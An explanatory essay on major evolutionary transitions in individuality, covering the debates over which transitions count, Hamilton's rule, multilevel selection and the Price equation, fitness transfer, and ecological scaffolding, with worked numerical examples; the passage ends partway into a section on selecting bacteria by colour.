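# Major transitions in individuality and when composites become unified agents

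## What is a major transition, and what makes something one individual?

A major evolutionary transition, in the more common sense, is a change after which living things that once reproduced independently reproduce only as parts of a larger whole. For example, separate genes became linked in chromosomes. Two microbes combined to form the eukaryotic cell, the large, compartmented cell of animals, plants and fungi. Cells that had lived alone formed bodies, and some insects came to live in colonies where most members never breed. In a wider sense, the term also includes changes in how organisms store and pass on information, such as the origin of the genetic code. Researchers study how the parts came to cooperate and what a whole must be like to count as one individual rather than a group.

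It is hard to say whether a honeybee colony is one individual or many. It consists of a queen and many thousands of other bees, each with its own body and genome, so by an ordinary count it is thousands of individuals. But the colony also does what single animals do. Rainey (2023) points out in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* that colonies differ from one another and leave offspring colonies, which resemble the parent colony because they derive from the eggs of a single queen.

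A similar puzzle arises within a single bee, which is also a collection, though an older and more tightly integrated one than the hive. Her cells also vary, divide and resemble the cells they came from. They contain mitochondria, the energy-supplying compartments that still carry remnants of bacterial DNA, and a nucleus with chromosomes, which consist of genes. Rainey compares this nesting to a set of Russian dolls.

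### The 1995 list and the quarrel over it

Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995) was the first comprehensive attempt to treat the origins of all these levels as one subject. It lists eight transitions: the origin of life, the linking of independent replicators into chromosomes, the genetic code with protein synthesis, the eukaryotic cell, sex, multicellular organisms, animal societies and human language. Their later book for general readers, *The Origins of Life* (1999), covers the same transitions.

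In most of these, they saw that entities able to replicate independently before the transition "can replicate only as part of a larger whole after it". They noted other recurring features, chiefly a division of labour among the parts and a new way of transmitting information. They never claimed that every transition had every feature, and they admitted that the list was somewhat arbitrary.

David Queller, reviewing the book in 1997, remarked that it was really two books, one about inheritance and one about cooperation. The genetic code, for example, changed how cells use hereditary information, but it is hard to name the free-living things that gave up their independence when it arose. Language is a similar case. Daniel McShea and Carl Simpson complained in 2011 that the book's list of transitions lacked theoretical unity. This matters in practice because a biologist can learn little about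 what transitions have in common from events that share only their importance.

Szathmáry (2015), in *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0*, answered that the double approach is "a feature rather than a bug" because the two kinds of change tend to occur together. For instance, a body with different tissues needs a way for a dividing liver cell to produce liver cells, which is a new system of inheritance within the body. He did revise the list, reducing it from eight entries to seven. He divided each transition into three phases (the larger unit forms, persists, and then evolves further), which let him treat chromosomes as a late phase in the origin of cells and sex as part of the origin of eukaryotes. He also argued against listing sex as a separate transition because mating pairs do not become parts of anything larger and do not give birth to mating pairs. He added plastids,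 the photosynthetic compartments of plant and algal cells, which descend from engulfed bacteria.

In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality*, West, Fisher and colleagues (2015) count a transition only where two conditions hold: the formerly independent units can now replicate only within the larger unit, and so little conflict remains inside it that biologists can treat it as an organism. The table compares the 1995 list with Szathmáry's revision, and its last column shows the result of applying these two conditions.

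| 1995 list | 2015 revision | A new kind of individual? |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | Kept, as the origin of protocells (genes enclosed in compartments) | Yes, the genome |
| Chromosomes | Now a phase of the protocell transition | Yes, counted with the genome |
| Genetic code | Kept, together with the prokaryotic (bacteria-like) cell | No |
| Eukaryotic cell | Kept | Yes |
| Sex | Now a phase of the eukaryotic transition | No |
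| Multicellular organisms | Kept | Yes for animals, plants and fungi |
| Animal societies | Kept | Only some, among them honeybees, leaf-cutter ants and higher termites |
| Human language | Kept, as societies with language | No |
| Not listed | Plastids added | Yes |

The philosopher of biology Okasha (2022), in *The Major Transitions in Evolution—A Philosophy-of-Science Perspective*, also excludes the genetic code, sex and language from the major transitions. He argues mainly that only the narrower definition picks out events similar enough for one theory to explain, though he doubts that even this theory would tell biologists everything they want to know. For example, the origin of the first cell raises questions about how membranes formed that don't arise for the origin of the hive.

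Herron (2021), in *What are the major transitions?*, compares deciding what counts as a major transition to the demotion of Pluto. Astronomers set a criterion for planets and then had to apply it, even though textbooks called Pluto a planet. Herron compared eight lists of major transitions, the earliest from 1974 and the latest his own. Only the eukaryotic cell, multicellularity and eusociality (colonies in which most members help a few to breed) appear in all eight, while the genetic code appears in two.

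The narrow definition seems better for asking what makes something an individual, since it covers exactly the events in which a new individual appeared. However, it excludes some very important events. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, examine five events that other writers have thought both improbable and necessary for human existence. They class only three as major transitions, leaving out the origin of oxygen-producing photosynthesis and the origin of humans.

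A cooperative group is not necessarily on its way to becoming an individual. Multicellularity has evolved many times (Okasha cites at least sixteen origins, Szathmáry more than twenty), which may suggest a general tendency. But most bacterial lineages have stayed as they were for a very long time, and Okasha thinks it quite possible that moderate cooperation is a stable condition rather than a transitional stage.

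### What natural selection requires

Herron's own definition of a major transition is an evolutionary change that produces a new population of "evolutionary individuals", by which he means things that natural selection can act on. The classic statement of what this takes comes from the geneticist Richard Lewontin, who in 1970 gave three conditions:

- **Variation:** the members of a population differ from one another.
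- **Differential reproduction:** some of those differences affect how many offspring a member leaves.
- **Heredity:** offspring resemble their parents in the traits concerned.

Heavy honey storing will spread through a population of bee colonies if some colonies store more than others, well-stocked colonies more often survive the winter and found new ones, and the new colonies inherit the habit. If the daughter colonies did not resemble their parents, well-stocked colonies would still do better each winter, but nothing would accumulate from one generation to the next.

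The three conditions apply regardless of the members' size or what they consist of, so a gene, a cell, a bee and a colony can all meet them. Anything that does is a *Darwinian individual*. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith adds that things can meet the conditions to a greater or lesser degree, so we should expect intermediate cases. Okasha observes that Lewontin's conditions don't explain where the levels came from. The earliest life had no hierarchy of cells within bodies within colonies. Lewontin took this hierarchy as given and asked where in it selection could act, whereas researchers who study transitions try to explain how it arose.

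### Why a part would give up reproducing

Selection ought to make that hard. An organism's *fitness* is, roughly, the number of offspring it can expect to leave, and a worker bee that raises the queen's young in place of her own appears to be throwing hers away. William Hamilton's answer in the 1960s was that a gene can also spread through the relatives of its bearer. *Relatedness*, written r, measures how likely it is that two individuals share a given gene because they inherited it from the same recent ancestor. In ordinary two-parent species it is 1/2 between full siblings and 1/4 between half-siblings; between the cells of a clone it is 1. Hamilton's rule is that selection favours a costly act of help when

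rb > c

where b is the number of extra offspring the recipient gains and c the number the helper loses. Suppose an animal gives up one offspring and her full sister raises three more as a result. Then rb is 1/2 × 3 = 1.5, which exceeds 1, and the tendency to help spreads. If the two are only half-sisters, rb is 1/4 × 3 = 0.75, and it does not.

A worker's situation is slightly different, because she raises her mother's offspring rather than her sister's. West and colleagues therefore compare the number of siblings she helps to raise, multiplied by her relatedness to them, with the number of offspring she forgoes, multiplied by her relatedness to those. If her mother has mated with one male for life, both relatedness values are 1/2, so she does best by whichever option produces more young. Raising three siblings (3 × 1/2 = 1.5) is then better than having two offspring (2 × 1/2 = 1). If every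 sibling has a different father, her relatedness to them is only 1/4, so the three siblings count for 0.75 and she should breed instead.

But passing this test is not enough for a transition. If the number of half-siblings rises to five, helping wins again, by 1.25 to 1. The worker still gains twice as much from each child as from each half-sibling, though, so selection will favour laying her own eggs whenever this does little harm to the brood. West and colleagues therefore hold that a larger benefit from cooperation cannot simply make up for lower relatedness. In their survey, obligate multicellularity and obligate eusociality arose only in clones or in families founded by a monogamous pair, where helpers were as closely related to the young they helped to raise as to their own.

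Honeybees complicate this because their males develop from unfertilised eggs. A worker is related by 1/2 to her own son but by 1/4 to her brother, so she stands to gain by laying male eggs even when her mother has mated once. West and colleagues still count the honeybee as a completed transition, because workers destroy one another's eggs so efficiently that selection now favours workers that do not lay.

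### Fraternal and egalitarian transitions

Hamilton's rule helps explain a distinction that Queller drew in his 1997 review and nearly everyone has since adopted. A *fraternal* transition joins units of the same kind, usually close relatives, as when cells form a body or insects form a colony. An *egalitarian* transition joins unlike and unrelated units, as when two microbes formed the eukaryotic cell. Queller and Strassmann's lecture slides *What is an organism?* reproduce his comparison of the two.

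Relatives that group together start out alike, so at first they have no specialised abilities to exchange. They benefit initially from economies of scale (a clump of cells is harder to eat than one cell) and specialise later. Specialisation eventually requires most members to stop reproducing, which is difficult to sustain because any lineage that keeps breeding will outreproduce the rest. High relatedness makes it possible for members to give up reproduction. A skin cell, for example, leaves no descendants in the next generation, but the egg or sperm cells of the same body carry its genes.

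Partners of different species have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Each can do something the other cannot, so the union may benefit both from the start. But r between them is effectively zero, which makes rb zero however large b becomes, so neither can leave reproduction to the other. Szathmáry gives the example of lichens, in which a fungus lives with an alga and no fungal cell can ever give rise to an algal one. His 2019 lecture slides, *Major transitions 2.0 and human origins and evolution*, contrast a termite queen's chamber, his example of a fraternal transition, with the eukaryotic cell, where a reproductive division of labour is impossible. Both partners must keep reproducing inside the whole, and there is a risk that one will do so in a way that harms the other.

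In Queller's comparison, mutual dependence checks that danger. For Szathmáry, the check is fairness in reproduction, meaning that the partners copy themselves at rates that stay close to equal or at least under control. Two partners may be unable to live apart and still compete over which leaves more copies, so dependence alone looks like the weaker safeguard.

Any merger of people with machines would be an egalitarian transition. Rainey argues that such a transition between humans and AI devices is feasible, but he thinks human societies are unlikely to become anything like a beehive.

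### Three different questions

Calling something "one individual" can mean at least three things, and the literature often runs them together.

One question is whether natural selection acts on the whole as a unit. Lewontin's conditions determine this, and several levels can meet these conditions at once, as a hive, its bees and their cells do.

Another question is whether the whole is an *organism*. Queller and Strassmann call something an organism when its parts cooperate a great deal and conflict very little, so they class the honeybee colony as one. Queller thinks the separate word "superorganism" is unnecessary, because what matters is unity of design, not the number of levels beneath it. Okasha agrees and adds that if only the highest integrated level is the organism, then the bee stopped being an organism when the colony became one, though it is still a Darwinian individual.

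The last question is whether the whole is an *agent*, something whose behaviour an observer can explain as the pursuit of one consistent set of goals. The confusion here comes partly from the definitions. Okasha's rough description of an organism includes "a certain 'autonomy' or 'agency'", and West and colleagues describe a group that has completed a transition as acting with a single purpose. But West and colleagues call treating a colony as an agent that maximises its fitness "a heuristic approach", a way to predict its adaptations without following every gene. They don't claim that the colony has aims as a person does.

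Something can count as an individual by one criterion and not by another. A mutation that frees a cell from the body's controls on division lets its descendants multiply to the detriment of neighbouring cells and form a tumour. Selection acts on those cells, though they are not organisms in Okasha's sense. In some anglerfish, the small male fuses with the female until the two share a circulation, and Queller and Strassmann count the pair as an organism. But the pair's young are separate fish that must find their own partners, so by Szathmáry's argument about mating, the pair is not a unit of reproduction.

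Whether a group acts as a single agent may depend on the activity. West and colleagues describe the ant *Formica exsecta*, whose colonies behave as a single unit when foraging and disposing of refuse, while the queen and workers are in open conflict over how many males and females the colony should raise.

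## When does natural selection act on a group as a unit?

Natural selection can act on groups and their members at the same time, which biologists call *multilevel selection*. This means it can act on an ant colony as a unit even when there is conflict inside the colony. Selection at the two levels may favor opposite traits. A worker that lays her own eggs may leave more descendants than her nestmates, while a colony full of such workers raises fewer young than neighboring colonies. Biologists therefore need a way to work out how much of an evolutionary change comes from each level.

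### The Price equation

The usual method comes from an equation that George Price published in the early 1970s. It follows the average value of a trait from one generation to the next. If offspring have exactly the trait values of their parents, the equation for a population made up of groups is

w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(W, Z) + E[Cov(w, z)]

Here z is an individual's trait value and w is its fitness, the number of offspring it leaves. Capital Z and W are the averages of these within a group. A bar marks the average over the whole population, Δ is the change over one generation, and E is the average over all the groups, which are of equal size here. Covariance (Cov) measures whether two quantities vary together. It is the average, over all cases, of the product of the two quantities' differences from their averages.

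Mean fitness times the change in the mean trait equals the covariance between fitness and the trait across groups, plus the average of that covariance within groups. The first term is positive if groups with more of the trait leave more offspring. The second is negative if members with more of the trait leave fewer offspring than others in their group. *Group and individual selection during evolutionary transitions in individuality* (Shelton and Michod, 2020) adds a third term for *transmission bias*, a systematic difference between parents and offspring. Models of multilevel selection often set that term to zero.

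In one example, two groups have ten animals each, with eight cooperators in the first and two in the second. An animal's fitness is 1 + 2p − 0.5z, where p is the share of cooperators in its group and z is 1 for a cooperator and 0 for any other animal. Every animal's fitness therefore rises with the share of cooperators in its group, but a cooperator's fitness is 0.5 lower than that of a non-cooperator in the same group.

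| | Offspring per cooperator | Offspring per non-cooperator | Total offspring | Cooperators before | Cooperators after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 2.1 | 2.6 | 22 | 80% | 76.4% |
| Second group | 0.9 | 1.4 | 13 | 20% | 13.8% |
| Both together | | | 35 | 50% | 53.1% |

The share of cooperators falls within each group but rises in the whole population, because the group with most of the cooperators produces most of the next generation. The equation separates the two effects. Average fitness is 2.2 in the first group, 1.3 in the second and 1.75 overall. The first group is 0.3 above the average share of cooperators and 0.45 above the average fitness, and the second is equally far below on both, so the between-group term is 0.3 × 0.45 = 0.135. Within each group, the covariance is the effect of cooperating on an individual's own fitness times the variance of the trait, or −0.5 ×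 0.8 × 0.2 = −0.08. The two terms sum to 0.055. Dividing by the mean fitness of 1.75 gives 0.031, so the share of cooperators rises from 50% to 53.1%.

If the groups stay closed, this gain cannot last, because cooperators become rarer inside each group every generation. But if the members of each group share the cost equally, everyone's fitness is 1 + 2p − 0.5p. The group averages are the same as before, but nobody does better than a groupmate by not cooperating. The within-group term is therefore zero, and the share of cooperators rises by 0.135/1.75 = 0.077, to 57.7%.

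According to a theorem in *The purpose of adaptation*, natural selection raises average group fitness by an amount equal to the genetic variance in group fitness if and only if the within-group term is zero, meaning there is no selection within groups. This is one reason biologists care so much about policing and other arrangements that stop members from competing with each other.

### Two meanings of "group selection"

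The first term of the Price equation can be positive even when living in a group makes no difference to any of its members. This is a problem for defining group selection as that term, as *The genetical theory of multilevel selection* does. It also challenges William Hamilton's view that Price's method achieved a "formal separation of levels of selection".

Shelton and Michod's example is a population of deer in which fast individuals survive better. Herds with many fast deer will do better than other herds, although each deer's success depends only on its own speed. In the two groups of ten from above, if z is 1 for a fast deer and fitness is 1 + 0.5z, the between-group term is 0.045 and the within-group term is 0.08. The equation therefore attributes more than a third of the change to the herds, even though any arbitrary way of sorting these deer into unequal groups would have produced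 a similar result. Godfrey-Smith and Benjamin Kerr named such collections *pseudo-groups*.

Another method, *contextual analysis*, avoids this. It measures how an individual's fitness depends on its own trait and, separately, on the average trait of its group. For the deer, the group's average has no effect on fitness, so the method finds no group selection. For the cooperators, it gives group selection of 0.18 and individual selection of −0.125, where the Price equation gave 0.135 and −0.08. Both methods give a total change of 0.055 but attribute different amounts of it to group and individual selection.

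Contextual analysis also gives an awkward result when every group leaves the same number of offspring, perhaps because each has the same amount of food, but an individual's share of those offspring depends on its neighbours. The method indicates group selection even though no group is fitter than any other. Okasha examined both methods and concluded that neither is clearly the better way to separate the levels of selection. In Price's method, "group selection" means that groups differ in how many offspring they produce, while in contextual analysis it means that an individual's fitness depends on the kind of group it lives in.

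Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson tried to fix Price's method by counting something as a group only if its members affect one another's fitness. Okasha objects that an arbitrarily small interaction could then turn a case with no group selection into one with a great deal of it.

Altruism can evolve in populations that have no groups. In *Local Interaction, Multilevel Selection, and Evolutionary Transitions*, Godfrey-Smith considers populations in which each individual interacts with its nearest neighbours, so neighbourhoods overlap. He argues that it is a mistake to describe the evolution of altruism there as selection at two levels. Groups can also form without being built into the model. In the simulation described in *Emergent multilevel selection in a simple spatial model of the evolution of altruism*, colonies appeared and selection within them tended to work against altruists, so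 altruism could persist only if selection among colonies made up for the loss.

Hamilton's rule, from the previous section, describes the same process in a different way. According to *Price's equation made clear*, kin selection and group selection can both be derived from Price's equation, so they are not rival explanations of social behaviour. Cooperators are concentrated in one of the two groups above, so a cooperator's groupmates are more likely than average to be cooperators too.

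### Counting members and counting offspring groups

John Damuth and Lorraine Heisler distinguished two kinds of multilevel selection, and Okasha later made the distinction central to the theory of transitions. In the first kind (MLS1), which is the one discussed so far, a group's fitness is the number of offspring its members produce. In the second (MLS2), it is the number of offspring groups the group produces.

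Counting the new members a group produces can rank groups differently from counting the new groups it produces. Bourrat (2023), in *A coarse-graining account of individuality*, gives the example of one group that produces eight new members and two new groups, and another that produces six new members and three new groups. The first group is fitter if we count members but less fit if we count groups.

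Only the second kind makes the group a Darwinian individual. In the cooperation example, the animals could scatter after breeding and form new groups at random, and the calculation for that generation would be the same. Such groups influence which animals reproduce, but no group is the parent of another, so a group has nothing to inherit. A hive, by contrast, leaves daughter colonies that inherit its habits. *The role of the ecological scaffold* also equates groups with Darwinian individuals only in the second kind. It adds that in practice this kind is often imposed by experimenters on their populations, though it also applies to some natural processes, including transitions in individuality.

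On Okasha's account, a transition begins with the first kind of selection and ends with the second. This raises the question of what it takes for a group to have offspring.

### What counts as a group's offspring?

Godfrey-Smith (2009), in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, asks whether a herd of buffalo that grows and then splits in two has reproduced, or whether only the buffalo have. If only the buffalo have, it isn't obvious why we shouldn't also say that a new human is just many cells that have reproduced and arranged themselves in a certain way.

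Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Individuals*, argues that reproduction by a collective comes in degrees. He first sets aside two simpler cases. He calls genes and viruses *scaffolded reproducers* because they depend on outside machinery to copy them, and he calls a bacterium a *simple reproducer* because it contains its own machinery. A *collective reproducer* is made of parts that can themselves reproduce, and he scores it 0, 1/2 or 1 on each of three parameters.

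The first is the *bottleneck*, a narrowing between generations, ideally to a single cell. A bottleneck distinguishes reproduction from growth because the new individual has to be built again from the start. It also matters for evolution because a small mutation in that one cell can alter everything that develops from it. The second is the *germ line*, or more generally a reproductive division of labour, in which only some parts can give rise to a new whole. The third is *integration*, or how much the parts depend on each other and divide up the work of staying alive.

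| | Bottleneck | Germ line | Integration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1: one fertilised egg | 1: only eggs and sperm lead to a new body | 1 |
| Honeybee colony | 1/2: one queen, but with many workers | 1: the queen and the drones breed | 1/2: divided labour, separate bodies |
| Sponge | 1/2: an egg, or a many-celled fragment | 0: no cells set aside early for breeding | 1/2: enough to count as an organism |
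| Buffalo herd | 0: splits into large parts | 0: no caste of breeders | 0 |

Godfrey-Smith puts humans at the top of all three scales and gives honeybees as a clear case of reproductive specialisation. He also says biologists usually consider sponges integrated enough to be organisms. The other scores for the colony and the sponge are less certain because they come from applying his criteria to how each reproduces. For example, the honeybee colony could arguably have a higher bottleneck score, since all the later workers descend from a single queen even though a new colony starts with a whole swarm.

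Other cases score high on one parameter and low on another. An oak grows from a single fertilised cell but has much less of a germ line than an animal, because every branch can produce its own flowers. Aspens also send up new trunks from their roots, which is a bottleneck, but one much wider than a single cell. In the alga *Volvox carteri*, each colony starts from one cell and has specialised reproductive cells, but the colony is less integrated than an animal body. Slime moulds form when many separate amoebae crawl together, so they have no bottleneck, but they do have some reproductive specialisation, because only some of the cells become spores.

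*Conflict-reducing innovations in development enable increased multicellular complexity* compared species across several kingdoms of life. Species with a strict single-cell bottleneck did not have significantly more cells or cell types than others, but they did tend to set aside their germ lines earlier. The paper suggests that bottlenecks may contribute to complexity indirectly, by making an early germ line more likely, which then reduces conflict between cells. The comparison shows a correlation, so it cannot establish that order of events.

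The scores measure how clearly a collective reproduces, but they don't replace Lewontin's conditions. A population of high-scoring collectives would still not evolve by natural selection if its members were all alike. A fresh start is also not always reproduction. A caterpillar loses many of its cells when it becomes a butterfly, but one caterpillar can become only one butterfly. Without multiplication, some individuals can do better than others only if the others die, and the population can only shrink.

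### How parts become "de-Darwinized"

The parts of a collective usually become less distinct as reproducing units as the collective itself becomes one more clearly. Godfrey-Smith calls this *de-Darwinizing*, meaning that the parts partly lose the features that let natural selection have important effects on them. They still vary, reproduce and pass on their traits, but the consequences are smaller.

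The bottleneck and the germ line each contribute to this. All the cells of a human body descend from one fertilised egg, so they are genetically very similar, and selection among them has little variation to act on. They are never quite identical, however. Godfrey-Smith cites an estimate by Austin Burt and Robert Trivers that a human body has about 10¹² cell divisions a day, with a mutation rate of about 10⁻⁹ per letter of DNA per division. At those rates, every possible single-letter mutation would arise somewhere in the body hundreds of times a day.

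The germ line limits the long-term success of these mutations. A liver cell with a useful mutation may outgrow its neighbours, but its lineage normally dies with the body. In a set of reviews of Godfrey-Smith's 2009 book (Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues 2011), Dennett emphasises that location explains the difference in long-term success between a germ cell and a body cell. Natural selection is much less able to build adaptations when success depends on a thing's location rather than its own features.

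De-Darwinizing is a matter of degree and can fail. *Cancer and intercellular cooperation* reports the philosopher Pierre-Luc Germain's view that the cells in a body meet the minimal requirements for natural selection but are not a paradigm case of it. Most tumours die with their host, but *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey 2026) describes a few cancers that spread between animals, including a venereal tumour of dogs and a facial tumour of Tasmanian devils. These lineages have outlived the animals they came from and continue to evolve on their own, so they are Darwinian populations that began as parts of a body.

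Mitochondria are an intermediate case. They have lost most of their genes to the cell's nucleus and cannot go back to living as bacteria. But Godfrey-Smith notes that they still reproduce on a partly independent schedule inside the cell, and that the cell passes them on to its daughter cells more or less at random. They have therefore kept more of their Darwinian character than a chromosome, which the cell copies once per division.

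### Does fitness pass from the parts to the whole?

Richard Michod has described the same change in terms of fitness. His early models followed cells that multiply inside a developing group, where fast-dividing mutants can benefit while harming the group. A gene that restrains this competition, for instance by setting aside a germ line, can spread. Once it does, cells divide more slowly on average within the group, and the groups leave more offspring. He described this as a *transfer of fitness* from the cells to the group. It happens through altruism, which lowers the cell's fitness and raises the group's. As the transition continues, the fitness of the group becomes "decoupled" from the fitness of its members.

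A later model by Michod and his colleagues dealt with specialisation. In a simple version, a cell's fitness is its ability to survive multiplied by its ability to reproduce, and a group's fitness is its members' average ability to survive multiplied by their average ability to reproduce. A generalist cell that scores 0.4 on both has a fitness of 0.16, and so does a pair of generalists. If one specialist scores 1 for survival and 0 for reproduction, and another the reverse, each has a fitness of zero alone, but the pair averages 0.5 on both and has a fitness of 0.25. Specialising raises the group's fitness here because a generalist does each job less than half as well as a specialist. The group is therefore fittest when it consists of specialists, which have no fitness outside it.

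An experiment also seemed to offer support. Katrin Hammerschmidt, Caroline Rose and their colleagues evolved groups of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* under conditions meant to favour reproduction by groups. The evolved groups were more likely than the ancestral groups to persist over a generation when competing with a reference strain, but their cells had become less fit.

Hammerschmidt and Rose also co-wrote the main objection to reading the results this way. In *Tradeoff breaking as a model of evolutionary transitions in individuality*, Bourrat, Doulcier and colleagues (2022) point out that the experimenters measured group success over a whole group generation but cell success over only part of one, because doing otherwise was impractical. They argue that the two can never diverge if both are measured over the same events.

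If the number of bee colonies doubles every year and their average size stays the same, the number of bees must also double every year. Bourrat and colleagues prove a general version of this. They sort groups into size classes and let them grow, shrink, die and release new groups at any rates. Once the mix of sizes has settled, the number of groups multiplies by a constant factor λ at each time step. The average number of cells per group is then constant, so the number of cells also multiplies by λ. Fitness, which they measure as the long-term growth rate ln λ, is therefore the same for groups and cells. The only exception would be groups that kept growing or shrinking forever, which is unrealistic.

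The same reasoning resolves Bourrat's example of the two groups. Suppose both parent groups had four cells, and new groups grow to four cells before they reproduce. The first parent's eight offspring cells already make two full groups. The second parent's six are in three groups of two, which must grow to twelve cells in total. Over the complete life cycle, the first parent's cells and groups both double, and the second parent's both triple. The cell and group counts differed only because the observer took them before the second parent's offspring groups had finished growing.

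Bourrat and colleagues identify three quantities that biologists have called the fitness of a cell: its growth rate inside a group, the growth rate it would have if it never formed groups, and its growth rate across all events within and between groups. Only the last covers the same events as the fitness of the group. The other two can fall while group fitness rises, but this doesn't mean that fitness has moved from the cells to the group.

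Shelton and Michod reply that Michod never made the claim his critics attribute to him. They say the cell fitness that goes to zero in the specialisation model was always the fitness a cell would have alone, which they call *counterfactual fitness*. They agree that actual cell fitness and actual group fitness are equal in their models.

Their case for the counterfactual measure comes from the volvocine algae, the family of single-celled and colonial species that includes *Volvox*. A single-celled alga grows and then divides several times in quick succession, so a colony could begin with daughter cells that simply stayed together for a while. All the cells in such a colony descend from one cell and are practically identical. The within-group term of the Price equation is therefore zero, and the equation attributes all the change to group selection, even if living in the colony makes almost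 no difference. Shelton and Michod divide the change in a different way:

w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(Δw, z) + Cov(Ω, z)

Ω is the fitness a cell with the same traits would have in a population without real groups, and Δw is the difference the group makes. If the groups are pseudo-groups, Δw is zero. In the model, larger colonies protect cells from death, so cells evolve to divide their resources between growth and survival in a way that would harm a solitary cell. As Ω falls, the cells become parts that cannot do well alone. An ordinary count of births would not reveal this, because the actual fitness of the cells equals that of the groups at every stage.

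Bourrat and colleagues accept that the counterfactual measure is useful for detecting tradeoffs, but they reject the idea of a transfer because a cell can't hand over fitness that no cell actually has. They also argue that the fall in counterfactual fitness doesn't cause the transition. In experiments that select yeast for sinking quickly, the yeast forms branching clusters, and its cells become elongated because this lets more of them fit into a cluster. Long cells are worse for yeast living alone, but the clusters would evolve in the same way even if long cells were better for solitary yeast too.

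One proposal is to look for the point at which a group escapes a limit that constrained its ancestors. In cyanobacteria, for example, oxygen from photosynthesis damages the enzyme that fixes nitrogen, so a single cell cannot photosynthesise and fix nitrogen at the same time. A group can do both at once by dividing the two jobs between different cells.

The objection seems right about the word "transfer", and Shelton and Michod concede the arithmetic behind it. The rest of Michod's account is still informative, but it describes how parts depend on the whole. A very low counterfactual fitness shows that a part does badly without the whole, but not that the whole has offspring of its own, which the second kind of multilevel selection requires. Likewise, a drop in the growth rate of the parts is weak evidence for a new individual unless the researcher has followed parts and wholes through the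 same complete life cycles.

The equality of the two fitnesses also creates a difficulty for Okasha. He argued that a group's fitness depends on properties of its members that need not be their fitnesses, so selection on groups could be objectively independent of selection on members. Bourrat answers that the apparent independence comes from measuring the two fitnesses in different environments. Godfrey-Smith and Kerr took a more pragmatic view, treating the two kinds of multilevel selection as ways of modelling that suit different stages of a transition. Bourrat finds this incomplete because it doesn't explain why biologists should treat the group at the final stage as a real individual with its own fitness.

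Bourrat's own answer is that an individual is a useful summary of what its parts are doing, much as physicists describe a gas by its temperature and ignore the separate molecules. A collection counts as an individual if treating it as one makes predictions easier, or makes possible some that nobody could otherwise obtain. A beekeeper can estimate next year's number of hives from this year's without following a single bee. The same approach would fail for a crowd of bees from different hives at a patch of clover, because next week the crowd will consist of different bees. The hive and the crowd differ in this way regardless of who is predicting, but individuality on this view still depends partly on the predictor's limits, which is a weaker claim than Okasha's.

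## How do collections of separate parts begin to reproduce as one?

Reproduction by a body or a hive is complicated enough that natural selection must have shaped it. But selection among groups can only improve how groups reproduce if they already reproduce, with offspring that resemble them. The first clumps of cells could not reproduce in this way. If biologists explain the origin of group reproduction by selection among groups, they assume what they need to explain.

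Groups can sometimes begin to reproduce by adapting mechanisms their cells already have, which biologists call *co-option*. In the volvocine algae, for example, colonies arose through changes to controls on cell division that their single-celled relatives already had. Black, Bourrat and Rainey (2019), in *Ecological scaffolding and the evolution of individuality*, accept such cases but ask whether groups could begin to reproduce without co-option. They propose that the environment can at first perform functions that groups cannot perform themselves, an idea they call *ecological scaffolding*.

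### Reeds in a pond

Rainey illustrates the idea with bacteria in a pond. The bacteria use up most of the oxygen in the water, so they would grow better at the surface, but they need something there to hold on to, which reeds provide. One cell settles on each reed, and its descendants form a mat around the stem. Eventually the mat becomes too heavy and sinks, leaving the reed vacant. Cells from another mat can then drift over and start a new mat there.

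This arrangement lets the mats meet all three of Lewontin's conditions. The gaps between the reeds keep the mats separate, so they can differ from one another. A mat that lasts longer or sheds more cells will colonise more vacant reeds. A single cell founds each new mat, so the new mat resembles the one that cell came from. The bacteria cannot form a multicellular organism, and the mats would stop being Darwinian individuals if the reeds disappeared.

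Selection now acts on two timescales. Within a mat, it favours the cells that divide fastest. Over the longer period in which mats die and replace one another, it may favour a different kind of cell. A cell that uses resources to make glue grows more slowly than its neighbours, but a mat of such cells may hold together longer and leave more descendants.

### How the timing of dispersal changes selection

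Black and colleagues modeled this mathematically. Each patch of food starts with one cell, whose descendants multiply until they use up the food and then begin to die. At a fixed interval, an outside event such as wind or a tide carries cells to a fresh set of patches. The model pools all the living cells and draws one at random for each new patch, so a patch with twice as many living cells has, on average, twice as many offspring patches.

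The time before dispersal can determine which type of cell founds more new patches. As a hypothetical example, suppose a fast-growing cell founds one patch and a slow-growing cell founds another. After 10 units of time, the fast patch has 800 living cells and the slow patch has 200, so dispersal would give the fast type 80% of the new patches. After 30 units, the fast cells have run out of food and only 100 remain alive, while the slow patch has 300. Dispersal would then give the slow type 75% of the new patches, even though the fast type would outcompete it in any patch they shared.

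The simulations gave the same result. They began with cells whose patches reached their largest population after 16.5 units of time, and ran for 200 rounds of dispersal. When cells dispersed every 10 units, growth rates rose to the maximum the model allowed. When they dispersed every 30 units, growth rates fell and the patches had more living cells left to disperse. Faster-growing mutants still arose and outcompeted their neighbours, but because every new patch began with one cell, slow-growing cells regularly had a patch to themselves.

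Black and colleagues point out that changes in the cells' growth rate fully explain this result, so it gives no reason to treat a patch as an organism. They therefore looked for a trait that would make little sense for a cell on its own. In a second version of the model, cells sometimes produce a sterile type that consumes food but cannot divide or disperse, much like an animal's body cells. Selection eliminated the sterile cells when they did nothing useful. When they helped the other cells disperse, and dispersal was slow, the probability of producing one at each division settled at about 0.08. When dispersal was fast, sterile cells spread only if cells could evolve to grow so quickly that they ran short of food before dispersal.

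This second result is more informative about transitions because it involves a reproductive division of labour. However, Black and colleagues built the sterile cells' ability to help into the model. The model shows that selection can favour such helpers once they exist, but it gives little evidence about how likely they are to arise.

Hamilton's rule could also account for the sterile cells, because all the cells in a patch descend from one founder and so are closely related. Black and colleagues object that this explanation leaves out why they are related, which is that the environment delivers one cell to each patch. The two accounts seem compatible, since the scaffold is one way to produce high relatedness.

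### Selecting bacteria by colour

The offspring of a patch of nearly identical cells resemble their parent almost automatically. Resemblance is not automatic when a group combines two kinds of organism, as in an egalitarian transition, because each kind multiplies at its own rate. A group with a good mixture may therefore leave offspring with a bad one.

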